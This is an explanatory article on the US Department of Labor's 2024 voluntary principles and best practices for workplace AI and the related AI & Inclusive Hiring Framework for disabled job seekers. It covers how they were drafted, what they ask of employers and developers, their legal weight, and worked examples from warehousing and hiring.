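# The US Department of Labor's AI principles for developers and employers, 2023 to 2026

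## The presidential order and the drafting, 2023 to May 2024

*Artificial Intelligence and Worker Well-being* is a set of voluntary guidelines that the US Department of Labor published in 2024 for companies that build workplace AI and for employers that use it. It came in two parts: eight one-sentence principles in May ("the Principles") and, in October, a longer list of recommended steps for putting them into practice ("the Best Practices"). In September 2024, the Partnership on Employment & Accessible Technology (PEAT), which the Department funds, published the related AI & Inclusive Hiring Framework, about disabled job seekers and AI hiring tools. None of these texts had legal force. President Trump revoked the order behind them on 20 January 2025, and according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Protecting and empowering workers in an age of artificial intelligence*, relevant documents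 then disappeared from public websites.

### What the order could and could not do

That order was the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. A president can use one to tell departments what to work on and by when, and to direct them to use powers that Congress has already given them, but not to pass a new law or spend money that Congress has not approved. The next president can revoke it. Under the closing provisions of Biden's order, agencies had to carry it out within existing law and available funds, and nobody gained a right to enforce it against the government in court. Biden also left the independent regulatory agencies out of his definition of "agency", so he instructed the Secretary of Labor to act but only encouraged agencies such as the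 Federal Trade Commission to do so.

How much an order can require of private companies depends on the statute behind it. Elsewhere in the same order, Biden used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report safety test results to the Department of Commerce. He invoked no comparable statute for the principles on workplace AI, and instead asked the Department of Labor for advice.

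The Department's advice was what lawyers call non-binding guidance, which recommends conduct without creating a duty or a penalty. In the disclaimer to the combined October text, *Artificial Intelligence and Worker Well-being*, the Department of Labor called the document "non-binding" and wrote that it "does not require compliance". Two pages later, it added that an employer could commit to the Principles without adopting any of the Best Practices.

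Guidance of this kind can still have a limited effect on employers. In *Department of Labor, Including OFCCP, Continues Work on Guidance and "Promising Practices"* (2024), employment lawyers at Seyfarth explained that employers do not face enforcement merely for ignoring "promising practices", a label federal agencies often use for optional advice, and gain no immunity by following them. But the lawyers also noted that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for job discrimination, had warned in its own promising practices on harassment that omitting the recommended steps may, in certain circumstances, raise an employer's liability risk. They expected that promising practices on AI could come to reflect the industry standard.

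### Section 6(b), clause by clause

Early in the order, in section 2(c), Biden wrote that all workers need "a seat at the table, including through collective bargaining". He also warned there against AI that undermines rights, worsens job quality or encourages undue surveillance. In section 6(b), he turned these aims into tasks.

Under clause (i), the Secretary of Labor had 180 days to "develop and publish principles and best practices for employers", which employers could use to reduce AI's potential harms to employees' well-being and get the most from its potential benefits. The Secretary had to consult other agencies and outside entities, "including labor unions and workers", but only as the Secretary saw fit. The Department did not have to publish a draft and take written comments on it, as an agency writing a binding regulation normally must. It also had no duty to publish or answer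 what people told it.

The result had to include "specific steps for employers to take" and to cover at least three subjects:

- the risk of job displacement and the career opportunities that AI brings, including its effects on skills and on how employers evaluate applicants and workers;
- labor standards and job quality, including equity, pay, health and safety, and "protected activity" (conduct such as organizing or discussing wages, for which employers may not punish workers);
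- the data that employers collect about workers with AI and what they do with it, including transparency, engagement and, again, protected activity.

Clause (ii) required the heads of other agencies to "consider" encouraging adoption of the principles in their programs once they existed, where appropriate and lawful. An agency head could therefore comply by considering it and doing nothing. The clause was also the only route in section 6(b) by which the voluntary principles could gain some force, since federal agencies distribute a great deal of money and can attach conditions to it. The administration read the clause broadly. In a fact sheet of 29 April, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024), the White House announced that agencies were "starting work to establish these practices as requirements" for employers with federal funding, where the law allowed. It is doubtful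 that any agency got that far. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI helped run a public tracker of the order, and its entry for clause (ii) was still blank at the last update in June 2024.

Clause (iii) called for guidance making clear that employers who use AI to monitor or augment work must still pay for all hours worked under the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal minimum wage and overtime law.

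Clause (i) mentions only employers, but the Department wrote for developers as well. It had decided to do so within five weeks of the order. In a blog post of 4 December 2023, which Workplace Fairness reprinted, Muneer Ahmad, senior counsel to the secretary, already described principles and best practices "for employers and AI developers". The Department does not seem to have explained the addition in public. A plausible reason is that many employers buy their AI systems, so the vendor makes the decisions about training data and testing long before an employer sees the product. The Department's *Artificial Intelligence and Equal Employment Opportunity for Federal Contractors* (2025), a guide from its office for federal contractors that survives in an archived copy, says that the laws this office enforces place no separate obligations on vendors. In a voluntary document, the Department could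 address companies that it had little power to regulate.

### The consultation

The administration began talking with unions about AI before the president issued the order. On 30 June 2023 White House officials held a listening session with eleven union representatives, and the White House published a summary on 3 July. The participants included Randi Weingarten, president of the teachers' union AFT, and officials of the Teamsters, the United Auto Workers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Writers Guild of America East and the AFL-CIO's Technology Institute. They described employers using AI to monitor the pace and quality of work, often with inaccurate results and more stress for workers. They also raised job cuts, unpredictable schedules, and creators' loss of control over their voices and likenesses. Some gave examples of AI easing the physical toll of repetitive or dangerous tasks. They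 asked for high-quality jobs that protect health and for a part in decisions about how AI enters the workplace.

The second request is close to the principle on worker input that the Department later put first. But the published list names six government participants, all from the staff of the White House or the Vice President and none from the Department of Labor. The session is therefore good evidence of what unions wanted from the administration, but weak evidence of how the Department drafted its principles.

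The Department held its own consultation in three 90-minute online sessions, open to the public, on 13, 14 and 15 December 2023. The topics Ahmad announced follow the three subjects of clause (i) almost word for word and add the privacy and ownership of data. Walls & Ceilings, a construction trade magazine, printed the schedule. The first evening was open-ended. The session on 14 December was to hear how developers and employers design and deploy AI, and the session on 15 December was to hear the views of workers, unions, worker advocates and AI researchers.

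There is little record of what people said at the sessions. The law firm Taylor English published short notes on two of them. According to its *The DOL Hosts First of Three Open Sessions Inviting Public Comment*, labor representatives, people from the software industry and officials of other federal agencies attended on 13 December. They shared concerns about algorithmic bias in hiring and pay, and about a growing gap between groups and regions that have access to AI and those that do not.

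Taylor English's second note, *The DOL Hosts the Second of Three Open Sessions Inviting Public Comment*, reports that IBM, Microsoft and the business software company Workday sent representatives to the 14 December session. Some speakers wanted a company's obligations to depend on whether it develops or uses a system. The Department also heard a recommendation to regulate by risk, as the European Union does in its AI Act, and leave low-risk systems alone. Other speakers worried about who answers for biased results, privacy, the displacement of entry-level workers, the lack of AI training, and the exploitation of foreign labor in AI development. Taylor English attributed none of these points to a named speaker, though it is a reasonable guess that the vendors made the requests about roles and risk. The concern about foreign labor also appears in the Best Practices, where the Department asked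 developers to ensure decent conditions in jobs that review training data, "domestic or abroad".

No transcript or full list of speakers has been found for any of the three sessions. For the 15 December session, which was for unions and researchers, not even a law firm's summary has been found, though one may exist. On its May 2024 web page, *Artificial Intelligence and Worker Well-being*, the Department of Labor credited the public sessions and input from workers, unions, researchers, academics, employers and developers, "among others". *Inclusive approaches to harness the benefits of AI for all*, a case study from the OECD Global Deal, a partnership on labor relations, adds that the Department met with most of the same groups and with government officials. Neither account gives names, dates or an example of a change the Department made because of what it heard.

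Who drafted the Principles is also undocumented, since neither the May nor the October text names an office. The available evidence suggests that the work was done near the top of the Department. Ahmad worked for the secretary, the Office of the Secretary issued the press releases, and the Solicitor of Labor, Seema Nanda, who was the Department's chief lawyer, previewed the draft in public. Seyfarth reported that Nanda told an American Bar Association meeting in Boston on 20 March 2024 that a "broader value-based document" was coming. She stressed engagement with workers, especially where they have a union, and also discussed human oversight, checking that a system works, and being open with job applicants about its use. All of these have counterparts in the Principles, so the Department had probably settled much of the substance eight weeks before it published them.

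### The timetable

The 180-day deadline fell on Saturday, 27 April 2024. The following Monday, the White House announced that agencies had completed all of the 180-day actions on schedule, including having "developed bedrock principles and practices". The order had asked the Secretary to publish the principles and practices as well as develop them, and the Department had not yet published either.

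The Department did release two pieces of companion guidance that day. Unlike the Principles, both mainly explain law that already bound employers. One was Field Assistance Bulletin 2024-1, *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Systems in the Workplace* (Looman, 2024), in which the head of the Department's Wage and Hour Division responded to clause (iii). She explained to field staff that a program which counts keystrokes and marks a worker as idle does not settle whether the employer owes pay for that time. An employer who underpaid people because of faulty timekeeping software broke the Fair Labor Standards Act, with or without the bulletin. The other was the guide for federal contractors, which Seyfarth's *Department of Labor Issues Comprehensive Artificial Intelligence "Promising Practices"* (2024) also dates to 29 April. If an AI hiring tool puts applicants of one race, sex or ethnic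 group at a disproportionate disadvantage, the contractor must show that the tool is a valid measure for the job, and cannot shift that responsibility to the vendor. The guide also lists optional promising practices, which are much closer in character to the Principles, since an employer could ignore the Principles without breaking any rule.

Stanford HAI's tracker confused these documents, recording the contractor guide as fulfilling section 6(b)(i) while noting that it didn't cover job displacement. The guide responded to section 7.3(a), a separate instruction on hiring discrimination with a 365-day deadline, so it had no reason to cover displacement and came out six months early. The tracker was last updated a month after the Principles appeared, so the error looks like an oversight.

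The Department of Labor published the Principles on 16 May 2024, 19 days late. They completed only half of the assignment, because their eight general sentences did not include the "specific steps for employers" that the order required. In its press release, *Biden-Harris administration announces groundbreaking AI principles for worker well-being* (2024), the Department promised that best practices would follow "soon". On its web page at the time, it advised readers to "review and customize the best practices", though the page contained none. This suggests that officials had written the text for a single document and then split it to get the Principles out, but the Department never gave a reason for the split.

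The Department of Labor released the Best Practices on 16 October 2024, five months after promising them "soon" and 172 days after the deadline. They were the first text to meet the terms of clause (i). For the order's first anniversary on 30 October, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reported that agencies had completed every action due in the first year, more than a hundred in all, "on schedule". The Department's own release dates contradict this for the Principles and the Best Practices. The order was revoked 96 days after the Best Practices were released.

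## What the Principles and Best Practices asked for

In October 2024 the Department of Labor repeated the eight Principles almost unchanged and added a disclaimer, 12 definitions and 31 bulleted practices. A saved copy of its web page from May has none of these additions. Of the 31 practices, 23 are for employers alone, five for developers alone and three for both.

In May, the Department wrote that employers should "support or upskill" workers during job transitions related to AI. In October, it changed this to "support and upskill" in the heading of the relevant chapter, which would have employers do both, but kept "or" in its list of the Principles a few pages earlier. The difference looks more like loose editing than a change of policy.

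The most important definition is that of worker-impacting AI, because the Department limited some of its heaviest requests, such as independent audits, to these systems. The term covers AI with the potential to "significantly impact workers". The Department's examples include any AI used in workplace monitoring, and AI that may affect health, safety, workers' rights or significant employment decisions. Those decisions include scheduling and performance standards as well as hiring and dismissal. The definition of worker data is just as broad and includes social media activity, wellness information and anything an employer infers about a person at work. The Department also defined "generative AI" but never used the term again, which suggests that it was thinking mainly of systems that score, schedule and monitor people.

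### The eight principles in order

The Department called its first principle, "Centering Worker Empowerment", the "North Star". Workers and their representatives, especially those from underserved communities, should know about workplace AI systems and have "genuine input" at every stage from design to oversight. This is the only principle without bulleted practices. In October the Department added one paragraph recommending early and regular input from workers and, where they have a union, good-faith bargaining over AI and electronic monitoring. It did not explain what makes input genuine or whether employers must respond to workers' objections. Its definition of underserved communities gives little help in deciding whom to ask first, because the examples include women, people of color, veterans, rural residents, people with disabilities and people without a college degree, who together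 make up most of the American workforce.

All four practices under "Ethically Developing AI" are for developers. The most demanding is to conduct impact assessments and independent audits of the worker-impacting AI they sell, and publish the results in a form employers can use. An assessment should state the system's purpose and expected benefit, with evidence, and evaluate its error rates, accessibility and risk of discrimination. It should also identify effects on labor rights and document any harm to job quality. Developers who followed this practice would sometimes have to publish unfavorable findings about their own products. Developers should also make their systems understandable to non-technical users, and may prohibit risky uses by contract.

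The list under "Establishing AI Governance and Human Oversight" is tied with the one on labor rights as the longest for employers. Under it, employers should not rely solely on AI, or on information from electronic monitoring, to make significant employment decisions. If an AI recommendation is "a principal basis" for such a decision, they should explain in plain language what role the system played and which data it used. If they use AI "in whole or in part", they should have procedures for appeal, human consideration and remedy. They should also have independent auditors regularly examine AI that affects workers, and should report publicly on its effects on rights and safety, though they may withhold proprietary information.

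Because these practices apply under different conditions, they leave some gaps. Suppose a manager dismisses someone mainly because of complaints from colleagues and partly because of an AI score. The worker should be able to appeal, but the practice on explanations gives the employer no reason to describe what the score contributed. A rejected job applicant should get an explanation but has no appeal under these practices, because the practice on explanations covers job seekers, while the one on appeals mentions only decisions that "adversely impact employees". The Department may not have intended either result.

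Under "Ensuring Transparency in AI Use", employers should give workers and their representatives advance notice of worker-impacting AI. The notice should cover the system's purpose and how the employer will use it to monitor people, direct their work or inform decisions about them. During electronic monitoring, workers should see a conspicuous notification. Where feasible, they should also be able to view and correct the data behind significant employment decisions. The Department mentioned that some union contracts also require workers' informed consent before an employer deploys a system, but it did not recommend this.

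"Protecting Labor and Employment Rights" has six practices. Employers should not use automated systems to detect or limit labor organizing, and should not monitor nonwork areas electronically. They should avoid systems whose harm to health or safety they cannot sufficiently reduce. Developers and employers should audit AI for discriminatory effects before deployment and publish the results, and should assess its impact on disabled workers and job seekers. Employers should also encourage workers to raise concerns about AI and assure them that they will not suffer for doing so.

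The next principle, "Using AI to Enable Workers", is about job quality. Employers should limit electronic monitoring to "the least invasive means necessary" for legitimate and defined business purposes, and keep it out of locker rooms and break rooms. They should consider a pilot before a wider launch, and make sure scheduling software does not leave people with erratic shifts or too little rest between them.

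In the chapter on "Supporting Workers Impacted by AI", the Department accepted that some employers will "inevitably" restructure or eliminate jobs because of AI. It asked employers to train workers to use AI systems before displacement happens, and to prioritize retraining displaced workers and moving them to other jobs in the organization "whenever feasible". It also asked them to look for ways to work with state and local workforce agencies.

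Under the last principle, "Ensuring Responsible Use of Worker Data", employers should collect only the data they need for a legitimate and defined business purpose, and tell workers promptly about a breach. They should not share worker data outside the business and its agents without "freely given, informed, and specific consent", unless the law requires them to. The Department's wording mentions consultants, AI auditors and companies involved in a merger in parentheses. It is unclear whether these are examples of agents, who can receive data without workers' consent, or of outsiders, who cannot. If they are outsiders, an employer would need each worker's consent before showing their personal data to the independent auditor that the Department recommends elsewhere.

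### Must, should and can consider

The word "must" appears six times in the practices, once in each of the six on labor rights. Each time, the Department was restating an existing duty: to comply with the law on labor organizing, workplace safety, wages and discrimination, to offer disabled people a way to request accommodations, and not to retaliate against workers who assert their rights. Nearly everything else is a "should", sometimes softened to "should consider".

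However, the Department also used "should" for some things the law already requires, so employers could not safely treat every "should" as optional. It wrote that employers "should" bargain in good faith with a union over AI. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the law on unions, states in its guide *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative* that employers have a legal duty to bargain in good faith over wages, hours and working conditions. The Department also wrote that employers "should" comply with relevant laws on disability and genetic data, and that they "should not" use AI to reduce wages that workers are legally due.

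The wording is weakest on sharing the gains from AI. Employers whose productivity or profits rise because of AI "can consider" how workers might share in the benefits, for example through higher wages, payment for the use of their data, or shorter hours without loss of pay. Acting Secretary Julie Su used much stronger wording in her introduction, writing that workers "should share in the benefits and rewards" of AI, and the Department did not explain the difference.

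Even the six "must" sentences created no new duties, since the document is non-binding and, under its disclaimer, does not "supersede, modify, or direct an interpretation of any existing statute". The Department let employers commit to the Principles without adopting the practices, explaining that adoption depends on what is appropriate for the workplace. It called the practices "simply examples for employers to potentially follow". The administration had already accepted pledges on similar terms in May, when the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Unveils Critical Steps to Protect Workers* (2024) announced that Microsoft and Indeed would adopt the Principles "as appropriate to their workplace". These terms make it hard to say what would count as breaking a commitment.

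### A warehouse, from purchase to dismissal

Suppose a company buys an AI system to schedule shifts, assign tasks and score each worker's productivity in a warehouse with 300 workers. The workers have no union, and the state has no special law on warehouse work.

Before the purchase, the company should consider how the system will change tasks, skills and job opportunities, and ask workers for their views. It should also audit the system for discrimination and publish the results. These steps are only recommendations, but the company must comply with federal anti-discrimination law whether or not it conducts an audit. If the workers had a union, the company would also have a legal duty to bargain, at least over the system's effects on them. According to the NLRB, an employer generally may not change working conditions until it has bargained to agreement or overall impasse.

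The Department advised a company launching a system to run a pilot and to tell workers what the system is for, which data it collects, and when it is monitoring them. These steps were also voluntary.

The law requires more of the steps once the system is running. Looman's bulletin on wage law discussed warehouse software that sets workers' routes and pace. If workers have to stay near their stations until the next task arrives, with no set time to return, the company generally has to pay them for the wait. It also has to pay for short breaks, generally those of up to 20 minutes. It may not let the system penalize workers for taking breaks to pump breast milk or for taking family or medical leave, if the laws on those rights cover them. Predictable shifts and adequate rest between them are only advised.

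Safety is less clear-cut. The Department advised employers to evaluate regularly how such systems affect health and safety. The law requires employers to keep the workplace free of recognized hazards that cause or are likely to cause death or serious physical harm, according to *Warehousing Standards*, a page from OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency. OSHA's *Warehousing Hazards and Solutions* links stress and fatigue to a fast work pace and continuous performance monitoring. But a tiring pace is not automatically a serious enough hazard to put an employer in violation of the rule.

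Suppose the system gives one worker a low score and her manager dismisses her. She replies that a faulty scanner missed part of her work. Under the Best Practices, the manager should have looked beyond the score, explained its role, let her correct the data and offered her an appeal to a human, but these steps are only advice. According to the federal government's *Termination guidance for employers*, every state except Montana allows "at-will" employment, in which an employer can dismiss someone at any time for any reason that is not illegal. A mistaken productivity score is not in itself an illegal reason. The company would break the law if the score had fallen because she took legally protected breaks, or if the manager used it as a pretext to punish her for reporting unsafe conditions.

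These federal duties did not depend on the Department's guidance, and the underlying statutes did not change when agencies withdrew two related documents. The Department of Labor's *Field Assistance Bulletins* page now lists Looman's bulletin as withdrawn, but notes that statutes and regulations set the legal requirements. The NLRB's *General Counsel Memos* page shows that the board's general counsel rescinded a memo on electronic monitoring in February 2025. The Best Practices had linked to the board's announcement of that memo.

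The dismissed worker would have a stronger position in California. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Frequently Asked questions on Warehouse Quotas (Assembly Bill 701)* explains that a state law in force since 2022 requires large warehouse employers to give workers a written description of every quota. Employers may not dismiss anyone for missing a quota that they did not disclose or that prevents legally required breaks. A worker who believes that a quota kept her from taking those breaks can request her last 90 days of work-speed data, and the employer has 21 days to supply it. The US Department of Labor only advised employers to give access to such data "where feasible".

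Five more states have passed similar laws, most recently Connecticut in 2026, according to *Warehouse Quota Notice Laws*, by the employment lawyers Sarchet, Anthony and colleagues. Whether a productivity score counts as a quota is disputed. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Fights States on Defining Quotas in Warehouse Safety Laws* reports that Amazon contested fines of $5.9 million in California and $10,500 in Minnesota. The company said that it compares workers with their peers and uses flexible expectations, which it does not regard as quotas. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries defines quotas more broadly, counting a "rate" or "production expectation" if it works like a quota. Connecticut's law explicitly covers systems that rank workers against each other and prohibits performance standards based solely on such a ranking, according to Sarchet and colleagues.

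### How specific the advice was

The Department covered all three subjects that the order required, but its advice on job displacement is the thinnest. When the Principles came out in May, the employment lawyers Kelley, Wang and O'Brien objected in *DOL Issues Artificial Intelligence Principles* that the Department had given no details on how employers could support displaced workers. The three practices it added in October only partly answer this objection, because the Department suggested no minimum amount of training, no notice period before layoffs and no pay during retraining. It was much more specific about how employers evaluate applicants and workers, which the order listed under the same subject as displacement.

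The Department's advice on labor standards and job quality was most concrete where it asked employers not to do something, such as monitor break rooms or use software that detects organizing. The Department also described what a notice about worker data should contain and when an employer needs consent. But it set no limit on how long employers may keep the data, and it said only that they should report breaches "promptly", without giving a specific deadline.

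The Department never explained how large an effect on workers has to be before it is "significant", or what makes human oversight "meaningful". A manager who spent ten seconds approving each dismissal that a system recommended could argue that the company had not relied "solely" on AI. The Department recommended training such managers, but did not ask employers to give them enough time to review a case or the authority to overrule the system.

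The advice on audits has similar gaps. The Department asked for regular, independent audits but didn't define independence or say how often audits should take place. It set no acceptable error rate and no test for how large a difference between groups should count as a discriminatory effect, though it referred readers to other federal guidance on discrimination. Two auditors could therefore apply quite different standards to the same scheduling system and both say they followed the Best Practices. The Department also set no minimum company size for audits. It noted only that the practices would not apply to the same extent in every workplace, so small firms had to decide for themselves whether an audit was worth the cost.

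The document has no enforcement procedure either. The Department named no office to collect the audits, hear workers' complaints or check whether companies kept their commitments. In its October press release, the Department announced that it was "aligning its own operations" with the Principles and Best Practices, but it gave no timetable and named no system it would change.

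## The AI & Inclusive Hiring Framework, September 2024

The US Department of Labor announced the AI & Inclusive Hiring Framework on 24 September 2024, about three weeks before it released the Best Practices. The Framework deals with disabled job seekers, whom only a few of the Best Practices cover.

### Who wrote it, and in whose name

PEAT published the Framework on its own website. A private contractor manages PEAT, but the Department's Office of Disability Employment Policy (ODEP) "funds and oversees" it on about $1.25 million a year, according to Zero Project's *An AI framework promoting inclusive employer practices for workers with disabilities* (2024). ODEP and PEAT wrote the Framework in collaboration with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

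Although one of the Department's offices had co-written the Framework, PEAT's website had a disclaimer that its material "does not necessarily reflect the views or policies" of ODEP or the Department, as K&L Gates' *DOL's AI Hiring Framework Offers Employers Helpful Guidance On Combatting Algorithmic Bias* (2024) pointed out. An employer who followed the Framework therefore could not be sure of following the Department's policy. The Framework had even less authority than the Principles, which were also voluntary but which the Department had issued in its own name.

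The Framework project began before Executive Order 14110, although some law firms described the Framework as a product of the order. On 17 April 2023, six months before President Biden signed the order, PEAT hosted a four-hour online "think tank" on AI in hiring. Officials there already planned to adapt NIST's general method for managing AI risks to hiring tools, according to the US Department of Labor's *Department of Labor gathered experts, stakeholders to ensure more inclusive hiring*. When the Department announced the finished Framework, it mentioned the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights but not the order.

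After the think tank, ODEP assembled a core team from government, disability advocacy, civil society, industry and AI ethics. ODEP and PEAT also held an online public dialogue and listening sessions with more than 50 people, including disability advocates, employers, developers and lawyers (PEAT, *Navigating Inclusion*, 2024). The employment lawyers Kelley, Wang and O'Brien, in *DOL Issues "AI & Inclusive Hiring Framework" Through Non-Governmental Organization*, objected that the Department listed no employers among the think tank's participants, although employers were the main audience. They acknowledged that employers joined later group sessions, but wrote that employers could not comment directly on the draft. The lack of direct employer comment is a weakness in a guide that hiring departments were supposed to carry out.

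### How hiring tools shut out disabled applicants

Most employers buy these tools rather than build them. In a 2022 survey by the Society for Human Resource Management (SHRM), nearly a quarter of organizations used automation or AI for personnel work, and 92% of those got at least some of their tools from a vendor. Only two in five of the buyers called their vendors very transparent about preventing bias. *AI & Disability Employment* (Cunningham, 2024), a slide deck by an ODEP adviser, cited these figures while the Framework was still in progress.

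A hiring tool can exclude applicants before it assesses them. The Department of Justice's *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Disability Discrimination in Hiring* gives the example of online interview software that does not work with a blind applicant's screen reader, a program that reads the screen aloud. A timed test that requires a keyboard has a similar effect on someone with limited use of their hands.

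Other applicants complete the assessment and get a misleading score. *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software* (2022), from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), describes video software that analyzes speech patterns to judge how well people solve problems. The software is unlikely to score someone with a speech impediment fairly, because the impediment affects their speech patterns and is unrelated to their problem-solving ability. The EEOC says a person is "screened out" when a disability lowers their performance on a selection criterion, or prevents them from meeting it, and they lose a job opportunity as a result. Screening someone out is unlawful if they could do the essential tasks of the job, with a reasonable accommodation if the law requires one.

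The usual checks for bias can miss discrimination against disabled applicants. Vendors often compare the average scores of different races or of men and women, then adjust the tool if there is a gap. But disabilities differ so much that a good average score for disabled applicants is weak evidence of how the tool treats any one of them. A tool that accurately measures a skill in most people can still fail for someone whose disability interferes with the measurement. The EEOC gives the example of a memory test in the form of a video game, which a blind applicant with an excellent memory cannot play.

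A reasonable accommodation is a change to an employer's usual practices that gives a disabled person an equal chance to apply for a job or do it. It could be extra time, a different test format or compatible equipment. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), which covers private employers with 15 or more employees, the employer must provide one unless doing so would cause "undue hardship", meaning significant difficulty or expense. The employer does not have to lower its performance standards or remove an essential part of the job.

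### NIST's method and the ten focus areas

PEAT built the Framework on the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST released in January 2023 at the direction of Congress. It is a voluntary method for any organization that develops or uses AI. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions:

- **Govern:** the organization sets policies, assigns responsibility and trains its staff, and keeps doing so for as long as it uses the system.
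- **Map:** it works out what the system is for, where people will use it and whom it could affect, so that it can decide whether to go ahead at all.
- **Measure:** it tests the system for the risks it has identified, before launch and regularly afterwards.
- **Manage:** it decides which risks to deal with first, acts on them, and prepares for failures, including by planning how to switch the system off.

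PEAT turned these functions into ten focus areas, each with practices, goals and sample activities. The table lists the main actions as law firms summarized them in Fisher Phillips' *Labor Department Provides Employers with New 10-Step Roadmap*, Workforce Bulletin's *U.S. Department of Labor Publishes New AI Inclusive Hiring Framework* and MMMPressions' *AI & Inclusive Hiring Framework*. The last column gives the closest match in NIST's own text.

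| Focus area | What the employer should do | Closest NIST function |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify legal requirements | Find out which discrimination, accessibility and privacy laws apply to its hiring technology | Govern |
| 2. Establish staff roles | Decide who is responsible for the tools, and train them | Govern |
| 3. Inventory technology | Record each tool's purpose, accessibility, risk level and status | Govern, map |
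| 4. Work with vendors | Question vendors about bias and accessibility, and set controls for the risks their products bring | Govern, map, manage |
| 5. Assess impacts | Evaluate benefits and harms with staff, independent assessors and job seekers | Map, measure |
| 6. Provide accommodations | Set up a way to request accommodations, and fulfill requests promptly | No direct match |
| 7. Use explainable AI | Get vendors' explanations of how a tool works, and give applicants a plain-language notice | Measure |
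| 8. Ensure human oversight | Define when staff may use a tool, and train them to interpret its results | Govern, map |
| 9. Manage incidents | Plan for failures, record them and handle appeals | Measure, manage |
| 10. Monitor regularly | Keep checking performance, legal compliance and whether accommodations work | Measure, manage |

The sixth area is PEAT's clearest addition. NIST's text mentions accessibility but has no separate step for accommodations, and its method does not fit them well. It lets an organization set its own tolerance for risk and respond to a risk by accepting it or transferring it to someone else. An employer cannot simply accept the risk of denying a disabled applicant a required accommodation. It also cannot count on transferring that risk to a vendor, because the EEOC's guide says that in many cases the employer remains liable for a tool that another company designed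 or runs.

Lawyers also disagreed about whom the sixth area covers. According to Fisher Phillips, PEAT recommended letting job seekers request an accommodation if they are "not comfortable" with AI in the hiring process. The firm called this potentially controversial, since no federal or state law explicitly required employers to grant such requests automatically. Workforce Bulletin, a blog by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, described only an ordinary process for reasonable accommodations. The difference matters to applicants who dislike AI but have no disability, because the ADA gives them no right to an accommodation.

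PEAT also sorted its advice by role, with separate starting points for leaders, hiring managers, and staff who handle accessibility, vendors or legal compliance. Legal Dive reported that PEAT told employers to start wherever made most sense for them and skip around if they liked. This makes the Framework less daunting, but an employer could finish its inventory, put off accommodations for a year and still be using the Framework as PEAT suggested, even though the ADA would not allow the delay.

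### An applicant who stutters

Suppose an insurance company with 2,000 employees is hiring claims analysts, who work mostly in writing, and one of the applicants stutters. The company wants to buy a tool that records applicants' answers on video and scores their problem-solving, partly from the speed and fluency of their speech.

Before buying, the company should ask the vendor how it dealt with bias during development, and whether it offers an accessible interface and alternative formats. PEAT's *Disability Led Innovation Beginners Checklist for Inclusive AI* (2022) adds the question of whether applicants can request accommodations through the platform. Charlotte Burrows, then the EEOC's chair, said in GovCIO Media's *New EEOC, DOJ Guidance Targets Hiring Discrimination in AI Tech* that if the vendor has not thought about accommodation, "that's got to be a warning signal". Suppose this vendor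 has tested for differences by race and sex but never with people who stutter. The company could reject the tool or buy it with speech scoring switched off, but in this example it buys the full version.

Next, the company should tell applicants in plain language that software will score their recorded answers, what the software measures, and how to ask for an alternative. An applicant who believes a recruiter will watch the video has no reason to mention a stutter in advance.

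The applicant reads the notice and writes to the vendor's help desk that her stutter may lower her score. Under the EEOC's guide, her message counts as an accommodation request even though she does not mention the ADA or use the word "accommodation". If the vendor ignores it, the insurer is probably responsible, even if nobody there saw the message. The insurer may ask for medical documentation if her disability is not obvious. It must then offer a fairer way to assess her, unless that would be an undue hardship. Extra recording time might not help, since the software could still count her pauses against her. A live interview with a recruiter or written questions would probably help.

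Human review matters most if she never makes a request. A trained reviewer who knows the tool handles unusual speech badly should consider what she said and not just her score. But the reviewer has to see her application first. In the SHRM survey, 64% of personnel staff said their organization's tools automatically filter out applicants the tools classify as unqualified. If the insurer's tool filters her out, a review of the remaining candidates won't help her, and she would have to appeal.

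Afterwards, the company should record the case as an incident, raise it with the vendor and check whether other applicants have had the same problem. Few applicants have a speech disability and some will not disclose it, so statistics may not reveal much, and one well-documented complaint could be more informative than a year of average scores. If the vendor cannot fix the problem, the company should stop using the speech score.

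Of these steps, the ADA clearly requires only the accommodation, though it also more broadly prohibits screening out qualified people because of a disability. The EEOC called advance notice a "promising practice", and PEAT recommended the appeal and the incident record.

A real dispute with some of the same features began in March 2025. In its *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) alleged that the software company Intuit required a Deaf employee to complete a video interview on HireVue's platform when she applied for a promotion. According to the complaint, she asked for human captioning and Intuit told her that she could turn on subtitles in the software, but she found no such option and had to rely on less accurate captions from her browser. Intuit allegedly rejected her and then sent feedback that advised her to "practice active listening". The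 captioning claim does not depend on whether AI scored her answers, which is the weakest part of the complaint. On that point, the ACLU described what HireVue's technology can do and said that she believed the feedback came from it.

### How lawyers read it

The Framework covers a narrower subject than the Principles and is more procedural. PEAT wrote it mainly for employers that buy hiring tools, not for developers, and mostly told them which policies, records and assessments to create. The Department recommended appeals only for employees, but PEAT also recommended a way for job applicants to appeal a tool's decision, according to Proskauer's *DOL Issues Framework to Guide Employers Using AI Recruiting and Hiring Tools*.

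Fisher Phillips, which represents employers, was among the most enthusiastic about the Framework. It wrote that companies that follow the ten steps will be able to raise "a solid defense" against accusations of AI discrimination. Venable's *Ten Focus Areas for Avoiding AI Hiring Discrimination* (2024) made nearly the same prediction. Both firms noted that the Framework has no legal force, but neither explained how the defense would work.

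The prediction is too strong as stated. Like other optional guidance, the Framework gives no immunity to employers who follow it. An employer can also violate the ADA without intending to discriminate. If the insurer refused the applicant a live interview that it could easily have arranged, its inventory and training records would not make the refusal lawful.

The records could still help in a more limited way, for example by showing that the company answered requests promptly. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, an employer that made good-faith efforts with a disabled person to find a reasonable accommodation does not owe compensatory or punitive damages for failing to provide it. But records can also hurt an employer. If the insurer had noted in its own assessment that the tool misjudges people who stutter, the applicant's lawyer would want to show that to the court. The ACLU made a similar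 argument against Intuit, alleging that the employee had warned the company's accessibility team about HireVue the year before.

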